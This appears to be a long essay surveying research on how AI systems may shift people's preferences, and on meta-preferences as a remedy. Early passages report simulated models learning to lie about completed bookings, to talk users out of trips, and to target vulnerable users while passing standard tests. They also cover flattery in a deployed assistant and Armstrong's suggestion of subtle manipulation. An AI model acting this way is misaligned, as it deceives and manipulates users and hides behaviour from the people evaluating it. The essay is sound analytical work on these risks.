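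The booking conversations come closest to the steering that the fourth step of the argument predicts. The model could not provide a ticket, and it learned to say falsely that the booking had gone through. It also learned to ask users whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who decided against the trip would be easier to satisfy because they would no longer need a ticket.

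Williams and colleagues then repeated the conversations about harmful habits with only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxicity as it had before training.

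Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It also improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. But in the booking conversations, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying about the ticket and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

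These experiments show that training on users' approval can find and reinforce manipulation when manipulation earns approval, but they can't show how often it would earn approval from real users. The simulated users who took up the harmful activity then enjoyed it and rated the model more highly, a set-up that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. Real users might regret the activity, complain or stop using the product. The experiments also can't show that anyone's preferences changed, because a language model playing a user has no preferences that last beyond the conversation.

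The simulated recommender users have a different limitation. Each has an exact taste at every moment, which lets researchers check the predictions but means that none of them has an underdetermined preference. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people have fixed preferences to find.

In response to the concern that the gameable users are unrealistic, Williams and colleagues argue that only a small minority of real users would have to resemble them. This is a fair reason to expect some targeting, but it assumes that such people give cues a model can detect, and the size of the harm remains unknown.

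### Flattery in deployed assistants

Some evidence comes from real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered people. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

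Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering responses about a personal conflict became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these responses as better and were more willing to use the model again.

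So flattery can change real people's judgement and lead them to reward the system that flattered them. But Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on those ratings, and the OpenAI episode concerned what the model said, not what its users came to want. Flattery also tends to confirm the view a person already holds, which makes it closer to reward lock-in than to steering someone towards a new preference.

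### Default or design flaw

Those who think systems that maximise approval have this incentive by default can point out that nobody has to design it in. Approval depends on what people believe and want, and almost anything a chatbot says can affect both, so its words can affect its reward by changing the person unless a designer removes that causal path. Removing it requires assumptions that are hard to check, and doing so may reduce engagement, which gives companies a reason not to try. More capable systems will have more ways of influencing people and should be better at finding them. Williams and colleagues used simple training and began with a well-behaved model, which still learned harmful strategies.

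Those who think designers can remove the incentive can reply that it comes from a particular way of scoring a system. A system that scores the future by a fixed record of preferences gains nothing by rewriting the record, and a path-specific objective gives no credit for effects produced by influencing the person. A simpler precaution is to take ratings from people outside the conversation. As Williams and colleagues note, a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses, although it can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. On this view, the experiments show what happens when developers train a model on the approval of the person it is talking to, a practice they can stop.

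The second side seems right that the incentive is not inevitable. The fifth step fails if it means that every value learner will have a reason to manipulate people, because some objectives create no such reason, at least under stated assumptions. But the first side seems right about what to expect from systems that maximise their own users' approval. The evidence for flattery includes a deployed product, while the evidence for targeted manipulation comes only from simulations. Those simulations are enough to justify precautions against targeted manipulation, but not to forecast it confidently.

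The proofs also concern only the objective that designers give a system. Everitt and colleagues leave aside whether a trained system would actually pursue it. If training produced a system with some other goal, that system might have a reason to manipulate people that does not appear in the designers' diagram.

Removing the incentive to manipulate doesn't solve the problem of underdetermined preferences. Each remedy requires designers to supply something the person may not have, such as a current preference, a default course of development, a list of safe changes or a fixed θ. A system with no incentive to change people will still change some of them. If its designers think some of those changes would be acceptable and others wouldn't, they need a reason for the distinction other than the absence of an incentive.

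## Preferences about one's own preferences

When Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, she expressed a preference about which of her preferences it should follow. Preferences about one's own preferences are called meta-preferences. They can also cover how a system should weigh a person's preferences and how those preferences should be allowed to change. Designers who need a reason to accept some changes in Alice's preferences and reject others could try to find one in her meta-preferences.

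### Four kinds of meta-preference

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt was interested in which desires people want to act on. *Recommended Selves* (Brown 2026) illustrates his view with an addict who tries to quit and fails. The addict wants the drug and also wants to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to determine what he does. Wanting to act on a desire is more specific than wanting to have it. In an example from Frankfurt (1971), a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but he doesn't want to act on the craving.

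In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen proposed that people can rank whole preference rankings. Alice might have one ranking of dinners by taste, another by health and a third that also counts the suffering of farm animals. She might think it best to live by the third ranking, next best by the health ranking and worst by the taste ranking. If she can't live up to her ideal, an assistant that knows this order can still infer that she would rather follow the health ranking than the taste ranking.

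A person can also want some preferences to count for more than others. If Alice says "Take what I say less seriously when I'm tired," she is expressing a meta-preference of this kind. The wishes she expresses when tired still count, but less than her other wishes. Armstrong's work on the subject relies mostly on meta-preferences about weight.

Finally, people have preferences about how their preferences change, which Ashton and Franklin (2022) call "preference-change preferences" in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste for opera from a friend but not from an advertiser. Caring about how a preference changes differs from wanting a particular preference. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wants to like them, to avoid missing out on dishes that contain them, but that wish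 doesn't specify who may bring about the change or how. By contrast, Nadia's likely objection to a seller choosing the order of her stories concerns only how her preferences change.

A person can disapprove of one of their own preferences without wanting to change it. Ashton and Franklin describe a guilty pleasure as something a person likes while disliking the fact that they like it, and they add that having one doesn't imply wanting to lose it. If a recommender detected that someone was embarrassed about liking reality television and tried to stop them from liking it, it would be wrongly treating disapproval of a preference as a request to change it.

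### A rule supplied by the person

Meta-preferences are appealing because the rule for resolving a person's preferences would come from that person. The demand for coherence leaves open how people should remove their inconsistencies, but someone who wants her rested judgement to prevail over her tired one has at least said how to resolve some of hers.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) makes the stronger claim that nobody can define a person's idealised preferences without taking meta-preferences into account. Economists who ask what Joe would choose with full information and complete self-control assume that these should guide him. Joe may disagree if he values spontaneity. On this view, each requirement that turns actual preferences into ideal ones is itself a meta-preference, which may be the economist's rather than Joe's.

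Meta-preferences could also distinguish Bob from Diana, despite their identical scores. Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, whereas Diana may wish she felt like exercising. Ashton and Franklin criticise several technical remedies for manipulation, including the penalty on preference shifts and path-specific objectives, because these fail to account for the shifts that people welcome. They think causal analysis alone can't tell welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. This seems right about Diana, but it depends on whether she wishes she felt like exercising, which her scores leave out. If she doesn't, the case for nudging her is much weaker.

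The idea of manipulation may already depend on meta-preferences. *New year, new research agenda post* considers an AI system designed on the assumption that people can't be manipulated. If people give high ratings to answers that deceive them, the system will infer that they love being deceived. Calling those answers manipulative means refusing to endorse some of the preferences that the ratings reveal.

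Kanwal and Tran use meta-preferences only to limit how a system pursues its aim. The system aims at a person's experienced well-being, which nobody can observe directly, and her meta-preferences determine which policies it may use. They might limit how far it can shift her beliefs, or stop it from setting her short-term wants against her longer-term values. Meta-preferences have a larger role in Armstrong's proposal, where they help determine the aim itself.

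### Armstrong's procedure

In 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda for turning one person's preferences, at or around one moment, into a single reward function. He presents this as constructing a function rather than discovering an existing one, and he estimated that the approach had just over a 10% chance of leading to safe AI.

Armstrong starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons in someone's own mental model between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor, or walking down an alley and risking a mugging instead of avoiding it. Each has a weight for how strongly the person feels about it. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as the person's preferences is a normative assumption. This assumption gets around the theorem that behaviour fits every reward function, because the comparisons take place inside the head. Someone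 still has to find them there, and Armstrong suggests identifying a mental symbol by what it predicts in the outside world, and using people's statements as evidence in situations where they are likely to be honest.

At any moment, a person has very few such comparisons in mind, so the system has to ask about the rest. Asking can create preferences, so Armstrong allows only "one-step hypotheticals", brief questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. This rules out any description long enough to sway the answer, which seems to exclude both of Nadia's stories. A conditional preference such as "If I hear a convincing argument for something, I want to believe it" would let long arguments back in, so he counts conditional preferences only if a short stream of information could meet their conditions.

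The procedure then sorts the answers by what they are about.

| What the preference is about | Example | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | That some people understand black holes | Enters the weighted sum |
| The person's own identity | To understand black holes oneself | Enters the sum, possibly through a different formula |
| The person's other preferences | To be more generous | Raises or lowers the weights of those preferences |
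| The procedure | That simple preferences should count for more | Changes how the procedure combines the rest |
| Itself | That all simple meta-preferences should count for less | Remains an unsolved problem |
| The finished reward function | That it should not lead to disaster | Helps designers check the result |

Next, the system groups similar preferences and extends them to situations the person has never considered. A fear of being mugged might become an aversion to violence and theft in every possible world. A commenter objected that this could be extremely hard. He valued conscious experiences that are good for whoever has them, but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having such an experience. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this.

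The extended preferences u₁, u₂ and so on then need a common scale, after which the procedure adds them together:

U = Σ_i w_i u_i,

where w_i is the weight of preference u_i after any adjustment by meta-preferences. Armstrong expects the sum to find compromises between conflicting wants. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

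The procedure adjusts the weights by first combining the meta-preferences with one another in the same way, then applying the result to the lower-level preferences. A meta-preference doesn't override other preferences just because it is on a higher level. For example, a vague wish to live up to some formal standard need not override a strong love for a particular person.

Armstrong also limits what meta-preferences can do. Each may refer only to preferences below it, since otherwise some would reinforce or undermine themselves. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so it would increase its own weight. Meta-preferences about the procedure may change how it combines other preferences but may not specify the result, so "give simple preferences extra weight" is allowed but "make the final function simple" is not. The designers must also choose a default method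 that runs before any meta-preference takes effect, even for someone whose meta-preferences reject it, so the rule for combining a person's preferences comes only partly from that person.

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. The default method fills this gap by giving both categories the same average value, so some positions on the belt end up with positive values, although the robot thinks it is bad for an object to move along the belt. The robot also has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, which outweighs each of its preferences about the belt and so removes the belt from the reward function. Another meta-preference, that eggs and cubes should be treated symmetrically, is too weak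 to make their treatment more than nearly symmetrical. Meta-preferences can therefore correct an arbitrary result of the default method, but in this example the robot happened to have the one that was needed.

Someone might also reject the finished function because a machine had produced it. Armstrong suggests involving the person in building it, which seems sensible. But he also says that if the function were safe enough, we might want the AI system to "subtly manipulate the human's preferences towards it". A commenter asked why the person shouldn't be free to alter the function instead, and warned that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less. Letting the person alter the function fits the proposal's purpose better, since the function was supposed to come from the person.

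### An invented illustration: Alice's dinner

Restricting meta-preferences to refer only to preferences below them can change which preference an assistant follows. Suppose Alice's assistant is ordering her dinner. Her earlier request for a healthy meal has a weight of 4. She is now tired, and her wish for fast food has a weight of 5. One meta-preference, the tiredness rule, halves the weight of wants she forms when tired. Another, the earlier-self rule, halves the weight of requests made by an earlier self, because she doesn't like being bound by her past.

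If the two rules apply only to her wants for dinner, the healthy meal has a weight of 4 × ½ = 2 and fast food has 5 × ½ = 2.5, so the assistant orders fast food. But suppose Alice adopted the earlier-self rule this evening, when she was already tired. If the tiredness rule also applies to meta-preferences, it halves the effect of the earlier-self rule, which then cuts the weight of her earlier request by a quarter instead of a half. The healthy meal now has a weight of 4 × ¾ = 3 and fast food still has 2.5, so the assistant orders the healthy meal.

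If Alice adopted the tiredness rule last month, it came from an earlier self, so the earlier-self rule could weaken it in return. If each rule weakens the other, both make the same cut, x, where x = ½(1 − x). This gives x = ⅓, and fast food again ranks first.

| What the rules apply to | Healthy meal | Fast food | Dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 5 | Fast food |
| Only the wants for dinner | 2 | 2.5 | Fast food |
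| The wants, with the tiredness rule also weakening the earlier-self rule | 3 | 2.5 | Healthy meal |
| The wants, with the earlier-self rule also weakening the tiredness rule | 2 | 3.75 | Fast food |
| The wants and each other | 2.67 | 3.33 | Fast food |

Alice has the same wants and the same two rules in every row after the first. The answer depends on whether her meta-preferences govern one another, which neither rule specifies. Armstrong's procedure would forbid the last arrangement because it is circular. It would permit any of the three before it, depending on which rule, if either, is on the higher level, so in practice someone has to assign the levels.

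### Unreliable advice and unfamiliar situations

Charlie Steiner, another AI safety researcher, was sympathetic to the proposal but doubted that its meta-preferences would be reliable. He writes that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them, so extra steps of this kind make him trust a system less. He adds that the procedure needs these steps because it repeatedly relies on single answers, each given without memory of the others, and never builds one explicit model of the person that could keep the answers consistent.

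Steiner's other main criticism is that most of the difficulty is hidden in obtaining the partial preferences. To extract one, a system has to work out which mental model the person was using, which requires much of the human skill at understanding other people. He compares the agenda to early work on image recognition, in which researchers designed features by hand. Large models that learned their own features eventually outperformed that approach. He would rather first find out what a system must learn about people, and fill in the design afterwards.

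Since 2019, language models have made it far easier to get a machine to discuss sensibly what people mean. This partly addresses the problem, but it does less to address Steiner's worry about bad advice. A system that interpreted Alice's tiredness rule perfectly would still have to determine whether to apply it to her other rule.

A comment on *Full toy model for preference learning* points out that people find it hard to use one scale consistently for things of very different value, and may not know this about themselves. If the weights come from their answers, this error affects the sum, and no meta-preference will correct an error they are unaware of. Because Alice's wants are as close as 2 and 2.5, a small error in either weight could change what she has for dinner.

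Armstrong's later work concerns what happens when the concepts in someone's preferences no longer fit the world. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes an AI system that is rewarded for images of smiling people labelled "happy" and then learns to change the labels. Until then, the smile and the word had always gone together, so the system's training didn't show which of them the reward was for. His approach is to have the system notice when the two no longer go together and produce several candidates for what the reward might have been for.

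Sometimes a concept has only one sensible extension. For example, a car painted a new colour is still a car. Other concepts have several, as when the old idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel. Armstrong considers some extensions of moral concepts successful, such as the one from "all men are created equal" to votes for women.

Meta-preferences also need extending to new situations. A pill might stop Alice from feeling tired but leave her judgement as poor as before. Her rule about tiredness would then still apply if it was about her judgement, but not if it was about the feeling. Armstrong says one could extend people's ordinary values first and then fit them to their meta-preferences, or extend the meta-preferences first and then fit the ordinary values to them. He doesn't know which would work better and thinks it is largely a matter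 for experiment.

### Finding out what people want to want

Most of the relevant experiments concern recommender systems. Brown reproduces a simplified formula for ranking posts. It adds the probability that a user will like a post, three times the probability of a comment, ten times the probability of a share and four times the expected viewing time, then subtracts penalties for things like clickbait. The formula does not measure whether users are glad to want such posts. Brown argues that recommenders therefore frustrate users' second-order desires.

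*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared young Americans' behavior with their stated preferences. Participants had a minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but did not engage with them more.

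Twenty participants then arranged a feed for one of three fictional users. Their feeds put trustworthy sources near the top and were less similar to an engagement-ranked feed than randomly ordered feeds were. This is evidence that clicks are a poor guide to what people would choose for a feed on reflection. But Kim and colleagues had excluded people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, and participants were designing for someone else. An ideal feed also isn't quite a meta-preference, since someone may want less gossip in their feed because it wastes time, yet be content to enjoy gossip.

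Other evidence is mixed on how far to trust what people say about themselves. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that people conveyed their preferences to AI systems better through choices than through written prompts. As few as two choices were as useful for prediction as a prompt, and people often picked the less accurate method. By contrast, *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that when users of the film site MovieLens guessed how they would rate a film, that single guess predicted their later rating better than all the site's own signals combined. This may be partly because the question was precise. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that when people judged chatbot replies, their requests about length tracked how much length actually mattered to them, but personal information improved predictions of their choices only slightly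 on average.

However, many meta-preferences shouldn't be judged by how well they predict choices. Alice's request to be refused fast food is useful because it doesn't match what she will order when she is tired. Researchers who scored it by how well it predicted her orders would discard it as inaccurate.

Regret may be a better sign, since it reflects a person's own judgment of what they did. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reviews earlier studies of phone use, including one by Lukoff and colleagues that sampled 86,402 sessions. The length of a session did not predict how meaningful or problematic it felt, but it mattered whether the person had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit. In another study, regret was highest when people got sidetracked from what they had set out to do. This suggests that many users want their original intention to determine what they do, much as Frankfurt's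 addict wants his wish to stay off the drug to determine what he does. It doesn't show whether they also want to stop enjoying the videos that distract them.

A system could instead ask people about their preferences while they are using it. *Compass* (2026) tested prompts that invite people to reflect on their social media feed and adjust it as they scroll. Participants made 73 of their 92 adjustments directly in the feed, and felt significantly more in control than people using a comparison system without the prompts. They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but neither difference was statistically significant. One person in the comparison group forgot that the controls existed. People may therefore have views about their own preferences that they rarely express because the controls are outside the feed.

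None of these studies asked people directly which preferences they wanted to have, or how they wanted their preferences to change. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask its users. Before showing something likely to change a user's tastes, it could warn them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it had inferred, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them disown it.

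Asking people what they want to want may help create the answer. Brown imagines an unhappy lawyer who becomes frustrated with her career only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. Thinking about the question leads her to endorse a desire to be a painter. A recommender system that asked what she wanted to want could have the same effect, and it would also choose when to ask.

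## Whether such preferences settle which changes are acceptable

Suppose Bob tells a recommender that he never wants it to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Its designers then have a reason from Bob himself to treat that change as unacceptable, which they could not get from his scores alone. Designers could follow such meta-preferences, or wishes about how one should change, if everyone's were clear and lasting. But meta-preferences are preferences too, so much of what makes ordinary preferences hard to follow may also apply to them.

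### Unsettled at the higher level

Armstrong's procedure relies on meta-preferences, but his earlier writing gives a reason to doubt them. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, he observes that most people have never worked out a consistent view of how to settle moral questions, so he expects chance to influence their opinions about this even more than their opinions on particular issues. He thinks chance also affects professional philosophers to some degree. When an argument shows that a principle they accept leads to a conclusion they dislike, they generally agree about the logic, but some give up the principle and others accept the conclusion. Armstrong thinks contingent factors often determine which they do.

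This is a prediction rather than a finding, and it concerns opinions about morality, not every kind of meta-preference. It seems most plausible for abstract rules. Few people have considered whether a rule about tiredness should weaken a rule about earlier selves, the question that decided Alice's dinner. But nearly everyone has met liars and pushy salespeople, and many have firm views about being lied to or pressured. A wish like "Don't mislead me to make a sale" may well be firmer than a person's preferences about what is being sold.

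When someone's meta-preferences conflict, appealing to still higher-level preferences may not settle the matter. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about a similar problem in metaethics, compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure. People also have fewer preferences at each higher level. Alice has preferences about dinner and a few views about which of them should count, but she probably has no views about how to rank those views.

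Frankfurt answered that a person can end the regress by identifying decisively with one desire, after which no question about higher levels remains. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a higher-order desire is only one more desire, so adding it to a conflict increases the number of competing desires without giving any of them special standing. Carlsmith has a similar worry about Harriet, who wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most of us hope that the wish wins, but probably because it is kinder rather than because it is about another desire.

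A defender can reply that designers only need a reasonable level at which to stop. Every practical system has to stop somewhere, as Armstrong's procedure does. But the designers choose where it stops, and in a case like Alice's dinner, that amounts to choosing the answer.

### When the higher-order view is worse

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes this wrongs the woman who owns Jim. His conscience troubles him, and he sets off to turn Jim in. When he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't go through with it and lies to protect Jim, then thinks badly of himself for his weakness. In a 1974 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality.

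An assistant that served Huck's meta-preferences might help him overcome his sympathy, since he wishes it had less power over what he does. This would be a terrible result, and the fault would lie in his meta-preferences. A present-day case might be a man who has learned to be ashamed of his attraction to other men and asks an assistant to help him lose it.

The best reply is that meta-preferences were only meant to help establish what Huck wants, not whether anyone should help him get it. An assistant could refuse because of what would happen to Jim. This reply handles Huck's case fairly well, but not that of the ashamed man, whose request threatens nobody else. A defender could say that his shame rests on false beliefs, or that his attraction outweighs it in a procedure like Armstrong's, which gives higher-level preferences no automatic priority. Either might be true of him, but neither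 lets his current meta-preference settle the matter. The first replaces it with one he would have if he knew better, and the second allows an ordinary desire to outweigh it.

### Steering people's views about being steered

If an agent can manipulate people's preferences by controlling the facts that shape them, it can presumably manipulate their meta-preferences the same way. Suppose Alice's assistant is rewarded when she is satisfied but must obey her rule about unhealthy food. It could gain more reward by waiting until she is tired and then asking whether she really wants to be so hard on herself. If she drops the rule, the assistant can order her a burger consistently with both her preferences and her meta-preferences.

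Asking people afterwards whether they approve of how they changed gives little protection. As Carlsmith notes, someone who could brainwash you could probably also make you see it as a kind of enlightenment. The converted Bob may be grateful to the recommender for opening his eyes.

Designers could instead count only the meta-preferences that people had before they used the system. The system could not change these, just as it could not change the reward function already in the envelope. But someone would still have to find out what they were, and the wording of the question may affect the answer. "May I help you explore new ideas?" and "May I change your opinions?" could describe the same recommender, and some people would presumably say yes to one and no to the other. The more strictly a system keeps to the earlier answer, the less it can respond when a person later changes their mind for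 a good reason.

### An invented illustration: Bob puts a price on being changed

Even a clear and firm meta-preference may fail to protect someone, depending on how the system uses it. Consider an invented extension of the example from Carroll and colleagues. As before, the first exposure to conspiracy theories scores −100, and each later one, which the converted Bob rates, scores 100. To keep the sums simple, doing nothing scores 0 instead of 10. Suppose the original Bob also objects to the change itself, apart from his dislike of the material, and attaches a one-off cost c to it. Exposing him at every one of H steps then scores

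−100 + 100(H − 1) − c = 100(H − 2) − c.

This is above zero when H > 2 + c/100. If c is 0, exposure pays from three steps onwards, as it did originally. If c is 500, it breaks even at seven steps and pays from eight. (The threshold is still eight if inaction scores 10 per step.)

With a higher penalty c, the recommender has to plan further ahead before it has an incentive to convert Bob, but the incentive remains. A recommender that treated each day as a step and planned ten years ahead, or 3,650 steps, would convert Bob unless c was at least 364,800. Designers cannot tell from Bob's objection whether c is that large.

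He could instead apply a penalty k to every step after the first that he spends changed. Exposure then scores 100(H − 2) − k(H − 1), which is negative for every horizon once k is 100 or more. But the original Bob is now scoring every later step of the converted Bob's life, much as under the initial-reward objective. This brings back the risk of lock-in, since someone who started out as a conspiracy theorist could penalize recovery in the same way.

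If a hard constraint limits the system to policies that respect Bob's wish, no later gain can outweigh that wish. But it is difficult to say what the constraint forbids.

"Don't change my views" would exclude helping Bob check his sources, and probably most news. "Don't show me conspiracy theories" might exclude an accurate report about a company that did conceal evidence. "Don't turn me into a conspiracy theorist" is closer to what he means, but almost any feed has some small chance of doing that, so someone has to decide how small a chance is acceptable. With "Don't manipulate me", whether cases like Nadia's are excluded depends on which definition of manipulation the system uses. A constraint works well when Bob's wish already contains the necessary distinction, as in "Don't show me things you know to be false."

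### Holding people to their present wishes

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, describes the problem of building AI systems that don't cause illegitimate changes in people's values but don't prevent legitimate ones either. A system that strictly obeys people's present meta-preferences can easily prevent legitimate changes. The converted Bob may tell his recommender never to let anyone persuade him otherwise. A woman who grew up in a strict religious community may want never to doubt its teachings, and an obedient assistant would keep from her the books that might have changed her mind.

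*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* follows the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum in noting that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them, sometimes in oppressive or addictive surroundings. There is no obvious reason why their meta-preferences would not adapt in the same way.

Writing down rules for which changes are acceptable may make things worse. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse". When a school measures learning by grades, students and teachers focus on what grades capture and tend to stop noticing what they leave out, such as curiosity. They are then less likely to see that anything needs correcting. Ammann imagines George, whose AI assistant suggests hobbies and communities that fit his existing values, which makes it harder for him to discover new values. An explicit rule about how George's values may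 change could narrow his attention as grades do for students and teachers.

A defender can reasonably reply to part of this that Bob's rule restricts only what the recommender may do to him, and leaves him free to change through friends, books and his own thinking. Similarly, an assistant could agree not to press doubts on the religious woman but refuse to hide books from her. This is less reassuring the more of a person's life passes through the system. If someone gets news, advice and company from one assistant, a rule restricting the assistant restricts nearly everything that might change them. Designers would also be making a value judgement of their own if they honoured the woman's request not to be persuaded but refused her request for protection from doubt.

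A commenter on Ammann's work argued, more ambitiously, that people don't want their ultimate values to change, and that only their opinions about means change. On this view, when people do expect to change their minds, their ultimate values include values about how the change should happen, and those can safely stay fixed. But the commenter conceded that real people aren't coherent enough to have unchangeable values and don't distinguish ends from means very well. A system would therefore have to guess which of a person's meta-preferences are permanent.

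### What an idealised self would want

Some of these replies appeal to what a person would think if they knew better. The best-known proposal of this kind in AI safety is researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of what a friendly AI should aim at, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry of the same name, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, could think faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up more closely together. It would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge.

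The proposal concerns humanity, but its method could also apply to one person. Its definition includes meta-preferences, since it refers to the people we wish we were. The method would also probably correct Huck, who would be unlikely to still think of Jim as property if he knew more and thought longer.

Carlsmith examines the metaethical view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. He finds the view most straightforward when someone is mistaken about a fact. For example, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing, and he would stop caring about it in this way if he knew. Most cases are harder because knowing all the facts doesn't tell people how to weigh ends that conflict.

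Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her idealised self has full information, it has presumably read the novel and regards the conversion as an insight, whereas she now sees it as close to brainwashing. On the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no independent truth about what she should value that could decide between them. An idealised self that reads everything also has to read it in some order, and a different order might lead to different values, which is the same problem Nadia faced with two stories.

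Someone also has to choose the idealising process. Designers could use the process that the person now favours, but the person may be undecided or may favour one that leads to a mistake. They could use the process that the idealised self would favour, but very different processes could each produce a self that approves of the process that produced it. Adding checks leads to another regress. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with further copies checking every step, then asks why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years.

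The best defence of appealing to idealised selves is that they can be useful without agreeing about everything. Carlsmith accepts that his own might agree on a good deal. He doubts that any remotely plausible version of himself would devote its resources to eating bricks, so he can call doing so a mistake even if those selves disagree about much else. Different idealisation processes might also converge, although nobody knows whether they would.

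Carlsmith denies, however, that convergence would give an idealised self authority over the actual person. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self and the process that produced it. In his view, what a person would value under ideal conditions is one more fact for them to respond to, and their response partly creates their values. He suggests treating idealised selves as advisers.

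A commenter replied that people with unsettled values have much to gain from following reflection wherever it leads, while people with firm convictions may lose something they think worth fighting for. If this is right, it matters who decides to defer to the result. Nadia might reasonably ask an assistant what she would think after hearing every argument. But if the assistant predicted the answer and led her there without telling her, it would have made that decision for her.

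### Judging how the change came about

Ammann proposes judging a change in preferences by its process instead of its result. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. Her main examples are people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he has been missing something and spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make members love it. A recommender shows Finley, who had no opinion of jazz, so many videos about it that Finley becomes obsessed.

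Daniel, Elsa and Finley all end up with the same taste, so the taste can't explain why Daniel's change seems fine and Elsa's doesn't. Ammann's provisional explanation is self-determination, which depends on how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Finley's case is ambiguous because the recommender made the choices and may have encouraged compulsive watching, but it used nothing like the cult's coercion.

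We can distinguish Diana from Bob on this account if we know more about them than their scores. If Diana asked her trainer for nudges and can stop them, she is directing the change. Bob neither asked for his change nor controlled it.

One commenter considered treating any change that acts directly on the brain as illegitimate, but noticed that this would rule out antidepressants. Consent seems to help, but people don't always know what a drug will do to them. Another commenter argued that someone could reasonably welcome a change that can't be stopped halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge where stopping in the middle is dangerous. Ammann agreed that her standard would sometimes forbid changes that were good from many points of view. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out. She accepted this because she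 thought giving up on legitimacy risked something much worse.

Nadia's case raises a different difficulty, because she can end the conversation whenever she likes but doesn't know there is anything to correct. If being able to correct the process requires knowing about the company's motive, the account implies that the company acts wrongly. But it may also rule out the coin toss, since Nadia doesn't determine the order of the stories in that case either. To allow the coin toss, we have to add that control by a seller is worse than chance, which doesn't follow from the idea of self-determination.

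Under Ammann's approach, designers therefore don't have to decide which values people should end up with, but they still have to make a normative choice about what counts as directing one's own change. This is an improvement if people agree more about the second question, as they seem to in the cases of Daniel and Elsa.

### Five conditions on change

Kanwal and Tran set out five constraints on how a system may change a person while trying to improve her well-being. Their cap on influence is one of them. The table applies each constraint to Bob, assuming that the conspiracy theories are false and his conversion is complete.

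| Condition | What it limits | Does it forbid converting Bob? | What designers must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between short-term wants, goals, commitments and values | Not if his wants and values all change together | How to measure conflict, and how much to allow |
| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction with events, judged by the person's final preferences | No, because the converted Bob approves | When and how to ask, and which events could have gone differently |
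| Bounded influence | The size and speed of shifts in preferences | Yes, if the cap is low enough | The baseline and the cap |
| Epistemic integrity | Growth in factual errors that shape preferences | Yes | The standard of evidence |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options when the system is unsure what the person wants | Probably, if conversion narrows what he will consider | How to measure options and uncertainty |

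Epistemic integrity requires that the expected error in each belief that shapes a person's preferences not grow from one step to the next. No rule based only on scores could provide this protection. It protects Bob from false theories but still lets Diana's trainer encourage her, since she can start exercising without believing anything false. Kanwal and Tran report that, in their earlier research, students' preferences about education rested partly on mistaken folk theories and changed when someone corrected the mistakes. The condition would allow such corrections.

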